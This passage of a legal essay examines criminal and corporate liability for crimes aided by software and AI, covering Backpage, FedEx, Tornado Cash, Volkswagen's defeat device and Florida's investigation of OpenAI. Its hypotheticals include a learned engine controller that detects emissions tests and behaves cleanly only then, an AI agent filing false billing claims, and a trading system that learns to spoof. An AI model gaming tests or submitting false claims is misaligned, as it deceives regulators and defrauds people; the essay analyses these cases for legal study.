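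The Court came to a similar view of copyright in March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices about infringement by its customers over two years, and a jury had awarded record companies a billion dollars. *ISPs Off the Hook*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, explains that the Court reversed because knowing that some users will infringe does not make a provider liable. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a copyright owner must show that the provider "affirmatively induc[ed] the infringement" or "sold a service tailored to infringement". This copyright rule does not bind a criminal court, but it would be odd to send people to prison on weaker proof of intent than the Court requires for damages.

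*Cisco v. Doe*, from June 2026, offers less guidance on a toolmaker's criminal liability than its facts suggest. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, alleged that Cisco had helped the Chinese government build a surveillance system that officials used to find and torture them. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports Cisco's reply that it does not customise products to facilitate repression. Whether it had done so would have been the central dispute in a criminal trial, but the Court did not need to resolve it. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that six of the nine justices held that courts cannot create new grounds for suing under one of the statutes involved, and that the other does not cover aiding and abetting. A developer that tailors a tool for a criminal cannot rely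 on *Cisco*, because Congress has expressly made aiding a federal crime an offence.

### Backpage and FedEx

In 2018 federal prosecutors charged seven people who created or managed Backpage, a classifieds website that carried many prostitution ads. The main charge came under the Travel Act, which requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. Just Security considers this mental state similar to the one required for accomplice liability, though the charge is not strictly accomplice liability.

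Prosecutors tried to prove it from what the staff did. Employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and published the rest. They coached advertisers on rewording their texts to get past the site's moderation. The company limited how many reports of child exploitation it sent to the national centre that collects them, and it pursued the prostitution market more actively after its main competitor, Craigslist, closed its adult section.

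Two executives pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In November 2023 a jury convicted three more, including Michael Lacey, a co-founder. It convicted Lacey of only one money-laundering offence and could not agree on most of the other charges against him. It acquitted two managers who had run the moderation.

The evidence of FedEx's knowledge looked at least as strong at first. Prosecutors charged the company in 2014 with distributing controlled drugs for online pharmacies that sold them on the basis of a questionnaire, without a valid prescription. They alleged that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had warned FedEx, and that it kept delivering even after learning that some pharmacy owners had been arrested or convicted. Its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial before a judge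 without a jury, and four days later the government dropped the case.

The prosecutors never explained why they dropped the case against FedEx. The judge had asked to hear from two DEA agents who had been in regular contact with the company and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. He had also reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended illegal distribution. A dropped prosecution sets no precedent, and this one may have failed on its particular facts.

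Just Security draws three tests from the contrast between Backpage and FedEx: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them. Backpage's editing helped people who needed to disguise an illegal service, while FedEx delivered the pharmacies' parcels like anyone else's. The tests explain the two outcomes well, but they provide only evidence of intent and can mislead, as the prosecution of a programmer shows.

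### The programmer who was not told

Navinder Sarao traded stock-index futures from London. In 2011 he hired Jitesh Thakkar, whose company near Chicago wrote custom trading software. One feature Sarao asked for, called "back of book", was meant to keep some of his orders last in the queue. The exchange fills orders at the same price from oldest to newest. Whenever another trader's order arrived behind one of these orders, the program slightly changed the size of Sarao's order, and the exchange then treated it as the newest. An order that is always last hardly ever trades, which suits a spoofer because he places orders he doesn't want filled.

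Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to help the prosecution. In 2018 prosecutors charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and two of aiding and abetting it. At Thakkar's trial in Chicago in April 2019, Sarao conceded under cross-examination that he and Thakkar had never agreed to break the law. The judge, Robert Gettleman, acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the jury began deliberating, because he saw no evidence of such an agreement. The jury could not agree on the other two counts, reportedly with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal, and prosecutors dropped them later that month.

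Thakkar's help was very specific. He built an unusual feature for a single customer, who used it to commit crimes. But it is hard to prove that a programmer wanted a crime to succeed without first proving that he knew what the feature was for. Coscia had told Park that he wanted a decoy, and a similar instruction to Thakkar would have made the case against him much stronger.

A trader who wanted the same feature today could ask an AI coding assistant for it. The assistant might produce working code in minutes, and probably nobody at the company that developed it would read the request. A prosecutor would have even less evidence of what the developer knew, although the trader would have received the same tailored help.

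### Software without a controller

Tornado Cash was a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency. Users paid fixed amounts into a common pool and later withdrew the same amounts to new addresses. A cryptographic proof showed that they were entitled to the money without revealing which deposit was theirs. The pools were smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum network that run automatically. In 2020 the founders gave up the ability to change the main pools, so they could no longer stop a thief from using them.

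One founder, Roman Storm, stood trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors said that the service had laundered more than $1 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. They concentrated on what the founders still controlled, such as the website through which many users reached the pools. The defence argued that Storm had built a privacy tool for lawful users and had no power over criminals who used it. The jury gave its verdict on 6 August 2025:

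| Charge | Maximum sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit money laundering | 20 years | No agreement |
| Conspiracy to violate sanctions on North Korea | 20 years | No agreement |
| Conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business | 5 years | Guilty |

Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors sought a second trial on the two undecided charges.

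Juries do not give reasons, but the split makes sense because the charge on which the jurors agreed concerned a business that Storm and his partners had set up themselves, while the other two tied him more closely to what the hackers were doing. A maker can therefore face more risk from an offence that covers running the service than from one that makes him a party to his customers' crimes.

Giving up control did not fully protect Storm, because he had made his choices before the contracts became unchangeable and kept running other parts of the service afterwards. It protected his colleague Alexey Pertsev even less. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. Part of the difference may be that Dutch law treats consciously accepting a considerable chance of a result as a form of intent, while American accomplice law generally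 does not.

Soon after Storm's verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, said that developers of "neutral tools" should generally not answer for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. He also said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". This describes how prosecutors intend to use their discretion. A later administration can change that policy, and it does not bind the states.

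### ChatGPT and the Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, faces two charges of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that, shortly before the attack, Ikner asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, among other questions.

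Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. He said ChatGPT had advised the gunman on which gun and ammunition to use, and on when and where he would find the most people (FOX 13 Seattle, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). His theory is accomplice liability. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that somebody then commits or attempts may be a principal to it. Uthmeier said ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person.

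His office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence and on reporting crimes to the police, going back to March 2024. It also asked for organisation charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found in public sources, and did not encourage illegal activity. It also says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to the police. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued in a separate civil case that it could not have known what the gunman was planning.

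The investigation was still open on 8 September 2026. FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that investigators were examining what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and what they intended by certain designs, and that Uthmeier expected to issue more subpoenas. He had also extended the inquiry to the killing of two University of South Florida students, whose suspected killer allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026) reports that Ikner's trial will not begin until June 2027. The delay does not prevent a charge against OpenAI, because prosecutors need to prove that somebody committed the crime but do not need to convict that person first.

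A prosecutor could prove two of the three elements. There was a murder, and a jury could find that specific advice about time and place furthered it, even if the same facts were available elsewhere. Likewise, an accomplice who reads a bus timetable to a bank robber has helped him.

Intent is much harder to prove. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that an accomplice "had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen or knew about it beforehand. Uthmeier has said he will look at "who knew what, designed what or should have known what", but a person who should have known is at most negligent. The state's civil case has the same weakness. In its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted"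 through misrepresentations and the "careless introduction" of ChatGPT. It also accuses Altman of disregarding the risk to human life. If proved, that might amount to recklessness, but not to the intent required of an accomplice.

Comparing ChatGPT to a person does not settle whether it would be guilty of murder, because a person's guilt would depend on what they understood and wanted. A librarian who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest is not guilty of murder. She might be if the stranger had also asked about ammunition and how many victims it would take to make the news, and she had understood why and kept helping. The law has no settled way to determine what a program understood or wanted.

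OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool does not fit the earlier cases perfectly. FedEx delivered everyone's parcels in the same way, whereas ChatGPT composes a different answer for each user. OpenAI can be as neutral as FedEx in offering everyone the same service, while a particular conversation looks more like the coaching at Backpage. *Taamneh* does not settle how this difference affects liability, because Twitter's algorithms selected posts that other people had written. The difference strengthens the evidence of assistance, but it does little to prove intent unless someone at the company knew that the model gave this kind of help and wanted it to continue.

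English law would give a prosecutor more options. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of assisting crime if he does something capable of helping and believes that an offence will be committed and that his act will help, even if he does not want the offence to happen. One version of the offence applies if he believes that his act will assist one or more of several possible crimes but does not know which. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users might well believe that its product will assist some of them in this way. It would then probably rely on the Act's defence of having acted reasonably, and the trial would be largely about its safeguards.

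### Florida's proposed offence

In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed supplementing existing law with criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that liability could extend to any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including one with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's business in Florida.

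Florida Attorney General Uthmeier sought criminal penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes. He said of AI, "It answers the questions, picks the hour, chooses the place," and argued that the company behind such a product is not a bystander. He had not yet had a bill drafted, and his office did not say what a company would have to know or intend for the penalties to apply. Lawmakers cannot consider the idea before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*).

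The proposal's most important omission is the mental state that prosecutors would have to prove. If they had to prove that a company intended to help with a crime, the law would add new penalties but reach few new defendants. If they had to prove no mental state, the law would create strict liability for a chatbot's answers to any user. "Distributes" could then cover a bank that puts another company's model into its customer-service page, although the bank had no part in training the model and may have little idea what it will output. Requiring recklessness would fit Uthmeier's complaints better, since he mostly accuses OpenAI of ignoring known dangers. A legislature could also make it an offence to fail to take reasonable precautions against a chatbot helping with crimes.

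The proposal also differs from accomplice law, which was not designed for a system that commits the harmful act itself. Uthmeier spoke of punishing companies "when their chatbots break the law", which could cover such a system as well as one that advises a human criminal.

### An accomplice needs a principal

An accomplice's guilt derives from a crime committed by someone else, called the principal. In the Florida case, the principal would be the gunman, and the dispute is whether anyone at OpenAI intentionally helped him. In the hospital case, no one submitted the claims knowing they were false, and the AI agent is not a person who can commit a crime. There is no principal, so the hospital's managers and the model's developer cannot be accomplices.

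Conspiracy fails for a similar reason. It requires an agreement with another person, and an AI agent is not a person. A finance director who discusses a fraud with her AI agent has not conspired with it, even if it replies enthusiastically. Similarly, two companies have not conspired when their AI agents settle on a price between themselves, unless people at both companies agreed to something.

Existing law repairs much of this apparent defect. The second part of the federal accomplice statute applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he or another person did it directly. The prosecutor does not have to prove that whoever or whatever carried out the act is guilty of a crime. The provision therefore covers an adult who sends a child to deliver drugs, and it equally covers a person who deliberately uses an AI agent to file false claims.

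A harder case arises when someone helps an AI agent that belongs to somebody else. Suppose a programmer publishes a tool that gets AI agents past login screens, hoping the agents will use it to break into strangers' computers. A company gives its agent an ordinary research task, and the agent finds the tool and uses it to break into a laboratory's server. The company has no guilty mind and the agent is not a person, so the programmer cannot be an accomplice to either. Prosecutors would have to argue that he caused the break-in himself.

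They might succeed. In 1985 the legal scholar Sanford Kadish argued that accomplice liability exists because of a limit on causation. The law treats a person's free choice as that person's own, so someone who helps with a crime has not caused it and can be held guilty only on a separate basis. If an AI agent's choices are not free in this sense, the law has less reason to stop tracing the harm back to the programmer. Causation could then be easier to prove than if a human criminal had used the tool. Courts have not settled this, and the programmer would still argue that the break-in was too remote from what he did, particularly if the AI agent had modified his tool or combined it with others.

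All these fixes work only if someone wanted the harmful act, or at least had the mental state the offence requires. The programmer did, but the finance director, who only asked for more income, did not. Treating the AI agent as the principal would not make her guilty as an accomplice, because an accomplice must intend to help with the crime and she did not know there was one.

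## How a company is convicted through its people

A company cannot form an intention itself, so a court that convicts one of fraud has to attribute a person's guilt to it. In the United States that person can be almost any employee, while English law traditionally counted only the people in charge.

### The American rule

The American rule dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). For most of the period at issue, the railroad's published rate for shipping sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, and federal law required it to charge every customer the published rate. Two of its traffic managers privately agreed to charge one Detroit dealer 18 cents to keep the dealer from shipping by boat instead. The railroad collected the full price and later refunded the difference. A jury convicted the railroad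 and one of the managers, who were fined $108,000 and $6,000 respectively.

The railroad argued that its board and shareholders had never authorised the refunds, and that the fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court replied that companies already had to pay damages for wrongs their employees committed at work, and that it was going "only a step farther" by applying this principle to crime. Its main reason was that the railroads profited from the refunds, and the law against refunds had achieved little while only individuals could be punished.

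This is *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The prosecutor must prove three things:

1. Someone acting for the company, usually an employee, committed the whole offence, including its mental element.
2. The employee was acting within the scope of the job. The traffic managers had no permission to set illegal rates, but setting rates was their job.
3. The employee meant to benefit the company, at least in part. The managers wanted to keep the sugar off the boats.

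The employee can be junior. The civil rule that the Court borrowed applied even when an employee disobeyed express orders. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that the quality of a company's safeguards does not affect its guilt under respondeat superior. A prosecutor may still decide not to charge a company because its safeguards are good.

The first requirement causes most of the difficulty in cases involving software. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that at least one employee must satisfy every element of the offence. In its example, an employee certifies to a government agency that her company has no conflict of interest with a contractor, unaware that one exists. A colleague knows about the conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false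 statement, but no employee has lied, so the company may not be guilty unless a court is willing to combine what the two employees knew.

### From directing minds to senior managers in England

The leading English case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A poster in the window of a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a shilling off. The reduced packets sold out, and an assistant restocked the shelf with full-price ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in his daily record without checking the shelf. A pensioner who had to pay full price complained, and the local inspector prosecuted Tesco.

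Giving a misleading price was an offence even without a guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if another person was at fault and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The Lords therefore had to decide whether Clement's carelessness was Tesco's own, and they held that it was not. Lord Reid reasoned that a company "must act through living persons", but that only some of them, normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, act *as* the company. Clement reported to the board through a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director, so his failings were those of an employee and not of the company.

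This reasoning became the general test for crimes that require a guilty mind, known as the identification doctrine. Lord Reid defended it partly on moral grounds, asking of an employer who has done all he can to prevent an offence, "how can he do more?" This is a fair objection to the American rule, which allows a careful employer to be convicted. But the doctrine also protects a careless company if the guilty employee is junior enough, and larger companies have more junior employees. Lord Reid denied that this favoured big business, because prosecutors could charge Clement himself, just as they could charge a small shopkeeper, but convicting Clement would not have punished Tesco.

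The identification doctrine became very hard to satisfy. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that in a 2018 case against Barclays, even the chief executive and chief financial officer did not count as the bank's directing mind in the circumstances. Parliament responded with section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. From 26 December 2023, as Clifford Chance (2026) explains, prosecutors no longer had to use the doctrine for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company was guilty if a senior manager committed one of these crimes while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

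On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced this rule with one that covers every offence in the United Kingdom. A senior manager is "an individual who plays a significant role" in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. The main exception is conduct that takes place entirely abroad and would not have been an offence if the company had done it. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the government's explanatory notes confirm that the company need not have authorised the manager to commit the crime.

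The new UK rule covers fewer people than the American one, but it applies even if the manager did not mean to benefit the company. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a company can be liable even when it is the victim of the offence, and good compliance is no defence.

Critics think this goes too far. Horder, in *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, written while the proposal was before Parliament, imagines directors who tell a senior manager to close a deal by one o'clock. She can get there in time only by speeding on the motorway. If she does, the company may be guilty of speeding too. Requiring an intention to benefit the company would not help, because she was speeding to benefit it. Horder sees more merit in a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions. That would bring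 back something like Lord Reid's distinction between employers who were to blame and those who were not.

### Australia and Canada

Australia's federal Criminal Code attributes the act and the fault separately. An act counts as the company's if an employee, officer or other representative did it within the scope of their job or authority. If the offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor must also prove that the company authorised or permitted it. The prosecutor can do this by showing that the board or a senior manager did so, that the company had a culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes attitudes, policies and working practices in the relevant part of the business, so a company can be guilty even if its written rules forbid the crime. It is hard to prove what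 a culture was and what it led to. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay mainly on American law, calls such theories "tenuous" and prefers to ask whether a company's controls could gather the information that the law required it to have.

Canada's Criminal Code has separate rules for negligence and other kinds of fault. Under section 22.1, an organisation is guilty of a crime of negligence if its representatives' conduct, taken together if necessary, amounts to the offence, and the senior officers responsible fell markedly short of the care that could have prevented it. Section 22.2 covers offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. For these offences, the organisation is guilty if a senior officer, meaning someone who helps to set policy or manages an important part of the business, acted at least partly to benefit it and was involved in one of three ways.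 The officer must have taken part in the offence, directed others to do the forbidden act while having the guilty mind, or known that a representative was committing the offence and failed to take all reasonable measures to stop it.

### Volkswagen's cheating software

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty over software that made its diesel cars look cleaner than they were. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* traces the scheme to 2006, when the company's engineers were designing an engine for the American market. They realised that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides while making a car that enough people would buy, so they decided to cheat.

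Regulators tested cars on rollers, using published patterns of speeding up and slowing down. The software detected these patterns and switched the car into a mode that met the emissions limits. On the road, the car ran in a mode that reduced the emissions controls and let it emit up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standards allowed. Prosecutors alleged that the head of engine development approved the project knowing that the cars could not pass without this software. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

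Volkswagen admitted three felonies, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* (2017) lists:

- conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act;
- obstruction of justice, for destroying documents;
- importing the cars by means of false statements about their emissions.

The criminal penalty was $2.8 billion. The court also put the company on probation for three years and under an independent monitor.

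Volkswagen pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether its employees' guilt was also the company's. Under respondeat superior, Volkswagen would have had little basis to dispute that it was. Engineers and managers knew what the software did, designing and approving engines was their job, and they cheated so that Volkswagen could sell cars. English prosecutors would have found this harder to establish in 2017, because a head of engine development is not obviously the directing mind of a global manufacturer. Under section 250, he would very probably be a senior manager.

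### If the software had found the cheat itself

Now suppose that the engineers had instead trained a learning system to control the engine, and had rewarded it for power, fuel economy and passing the official tests. A car on rollers follows a standard pattern and its steering wheel hardly moves, so the system learns to recognise a test and to clean the exhaust only then. A prosecutor would examine that reward closely, as with a trading system that learns to spoof. But suppose the engineers never foresaw what it would produce, and the company's employees honestly told regulators and customers that the cars were clean. A charge of fraud would then fail in most of these countries:

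| Rule | What the prosecutor needs | Where the case stops |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior (US) | One employee who committed the whole offence | At the first step: those who made the false statements believed them |
| Identification doctrine (England) | A guilty mind among those who direct the company | The directors thought the cars complied |
| Section 250 (UK) | A senior manager who committed the offence | No manager did, and the software is not "an individual" |
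| Section 22.2 (Canada) | A senior officer who took part, directed the act with a guilty mind or knowingly let it continue | No senior officer knew |
| Criminal Code (Australia) | An act by a representative, and fault in the management or the culture | Only if the culture was sound |

In the first four rows, the question of who benefited never arises, and the engineers' seniority makes no difference. As Slabe points out, an AI system is neither an employee nor a senior manager, though some scholars would change the law to count it as an employee.

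Australian prosecutors might get further. Employees made the false statements, which supplies the act. The company's culture could supply the fault if, for example, managers cancelled road tests to save time and discouraged engineers from asking how the system achieved such good results. The hospital's false claims would be harder to prosecute because the AI agent filed them itself. The prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that each filing counted as the act of the employee who had set the agent to work.

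American prosecutors seem unlikely to extend their own rule for now. Nyquist and colleagues report that in December 2025 two senior Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. The officials allowed for exceptions, and a later administration could drop the policy.

### What prosecutors could still charge

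Some of the real charges could survive the change of facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen bases the import charge on 18 U.S.C. 542. Part of that statute covers making a false statement in a customs declaration without reasonable cause to believe it. An employee who sincerely believed the cars were clean could therefore commit this offence, and respondeat superior would make the company guilty too. The issue at trial would be whether laboratory results gave her reasonable cause for that belief. They probably would, unless she had been told that the cars behaved differently on the road.

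Employees who don't know about a problem at first may also learn of it later. In the actual Volkswagen case, parts in some cars began to fail around 2012, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much strain on the exhaust system. According to prosecutors, the engineers explained the cheating software to two managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published tests showing far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. Employees then spent more than 18 months offering regulators innocent technical explanations.

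Either event could have led engineers to discover what a self-taught system was doing. Anyone who kept certifying the cars after that would know the certificates were false, and two people who agreed to keep quiet and continue selling could be guilty of conspiracy. Destroying documents to mislead investigators would be obstruction of justice, whether a person or the system had devised the cheat.

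For the cars sold before anyone knew, prosecutors would need an offence that requires a less demanding mental state, or none. If recklessness is enough for the offence, an engineer's recklessness can pass to the company in the same way as her knowledge. English courts have long held companies responsible for strict liability offences by ordinary staff. Horder cites a grocery company convicted in 1902 because a shop worker sold butter that was not what the customer had asked for. The newer British offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the 2023 Act, still requires a person to have committed the fraud.

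How soon a company can be convicted after someone discovers that its AI agent is breaking the law depends on who that person is. If a hospital's billing manager realises in June that the agent is overcharging and helps it to continue, her guilt for the July claims is enough to convict an American hospital company. In England she would have to be a senior manager. That depends on whether billing is a substantial part of the hospital's activities and how large a role she plays in running it. If she is too junior, the company is not liable for fraud under section 250 until someone senior enough learns of the overcharging and also helps it to continue.

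## Adding up what employees know: the collective-knowledge doctrine

Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, a company is treated as knowing the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it. Some American courts have accepted the doctrine in criminal cases, mostly for offences that require only knowledge. Others have rejected it.

Suppose a clinic bills an insurer for twelve consultations with Dr Hall on 3 March. A billing clerk knows about the claims but does not know that Dr Hall was on holiday that day. The manager who keeps the staff rota knows about the holiday but never sees any claims. Neither employee knows that the claims are false, so the clinic would escape conviction under respondeat superior. If a court adds up what the two employees know, it treats the clinic as knowing both that it billed for Dr Hall's work on 3 March and that she did not work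 that day.

The doctrine does a little more than add up what employees know, because a court that applies it treats the company as having drawn a conclusion that nobody drew. If a single person had known both facts, he might never have connected them, and a jury would have to decide whether he had.

### The bank and its cash customer

The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

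A willful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers. At trial, all three people were acquitted and the bank was convicted on 31 counts.

Each count carried a fine of up to $500,000. The opinion describes the actual fine only as far below the maximum. In *Silent Partners*, a reader's letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, Hersh puts it at $1.24 million, which would be $40,000 a count. The bank also paid a civil penalty of $31,000, according to *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act* (Zagaris, 1988).

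The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew about its duty to report, and two ways to find that it had willfully ignored that duty:

| What the jury had to find | Through one employee | Through the bank as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the duty | An employee knew about it | Several employees knew parts that added up to it |
| Willful failure to report | An employee willfully failed to file | The bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" |

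Aggregation appears only in the first row. The jury could add up employees' understanding of the reporting rules, such as whether several cheques counted as one transaction. Willfulness was a separate element, which the judge defined as a specific intent to disobey the law. The jury was to decide whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent by looking at how it had taught its staff the rules, checked that they followed them and responded to warnings.

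The bank objected that a jury could now convict it merely for poor internal communications, which is negligence at most. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide their work into small parts and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee put the parts together.

The prosecution hardly needed aggregation in this case. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, one of the head tellers, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". An auditor had discussed the rule with both head tellers. Nyquist and colleagues therefore read the decision as ordinary respondeat superior, resting on Murphy's guilt. The appeals court treated the evidence of intent the same way. This reading is awkward, though, because Murphy had been acquitted of helping the bank break the law. The jury may instead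 have convicted the bank for its indifference.

If so, *Bank of New England* looks more like a case of willful blindness, which means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The judge asked the jury whether the bank had "consciously avoided learning about" its obligations. Staff suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports, and the First Circuit thought their failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable could count as flagrant indifference. That standard is looser than willful blindness, because the prosecutor need not show what any particular person believed. But under either standard, some people at the branch were far from innocent, so the case is weak authority for convicting a company like the clinic, where the clerk and the rota manager did nothing wrong.

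### The Pacific Gas and Electric trial

In 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. According to *PG&E Convicted of Obstruction and Multiple Violations*, a summary by the US Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT-OIG), the charges concerned the company's record-keeping, its management of the pipelines' condition and its attempt to mislead federal investigators. To convict PG&E of the pipeline offences, prosecutors had to prove that it had acted willfully.

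Prosecutors told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that PG&E could act willfully through the actions of all its employees. PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined different employees' intent in this way. The judge refused in December 2015. Nyquist and colleagues explain that he distinguished combining "innocent pieces of information" from combining employees' knowledge of a duty with their disregard of it.

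For this he relied on older cases about trucking companies. In one, employees collectively knew that the company was breaking safety rules about impaired drivers, and the company did nothing. In all these cases, the law placed a specific duty on the company, and courts had read "willfully" to include plain indifference to that duty. Few fraud cases have either feature. The judge was also reviewing only what prosecutors had told the grand jury, and the standard for dismissing charges on that ground is very demanding.

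The trial jury received a narrower instruction, under which it could find that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) is therefore misleading when it presents the verdict as a collective-knowledge conviction that did not depend on any one person's guilty mind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2017) records convictions on six of the twelve counts, five for pipeline violations and one for obstruction. The sentence was five years' probation and a $3 million fine, according to the same court's *Petition for Summons for Offender Under Supervision*.

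FedEx made a similar complaint about the grand jury in its own case in 2016 and also lost. But the prosecutors' response suggests that even they saw aggregation as a way to prove what FedEx knew, not what it intended.

### Courts that refused to add

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Bank of New England's objection about poor communications in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). Science Applications advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts of interest while also working for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against knowingly false claims for federal money. A jury found sixty knowingly false claims, and the judgment was about $6.5 million.

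The trial judge had told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that the company had acted knowingly. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial. It pointed out that this instruction would treat a breakdown in communication as fraud, because the company could be liable even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if it had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

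The court added that aggregation was unnecessary under this Act, which defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a company's structure prevents it from learning that its claims are false, the government can try to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard instead. This reasoning applies only partly to criminal statutes, because many of them require more than recklessness. The court's worry about punishing honest mistakes applies with more force in criminal cases, since a conviction is worse than having to pay damages.

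Massachusetts prosecutors tried to add up employees' carelessness as well as their knowledge. *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.*, decided by the state's Supreme Judicial Court in 2010, concerned the death of Julia McCauley, a nursing-home resident with dementia. Her doctor had ordered her to wear a bracelet that set off an alarm and locked the front doors if she came near them. In January 2004 an administrative employee, whose boss had asked her to "clean up" the residents' treatment sheets, misunderstood and removed the bracelet orders. Nurses who checked the sheets over the next two months missed the change. One night in April a substitute nurse who did not know McCauley relied on her treatment sheet. The next morning McCauley left through the front doors in her wheelchair without a bracelet, fell down eight steps and died.

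Involuntary manslaughter in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct. The prosecutors wanted to prove it by combining several employees' acts and knowledge:

- the removal of the order;
- the regular nurses' knowledge that McCauley needed the bracelet;
- other employees' knowledge that she tended to try to leave;
- a nursing supervisor's alleged knowledge that the order was missing, and her failure to restore it;
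- the substitute nurse's failure to check for a bracelet.

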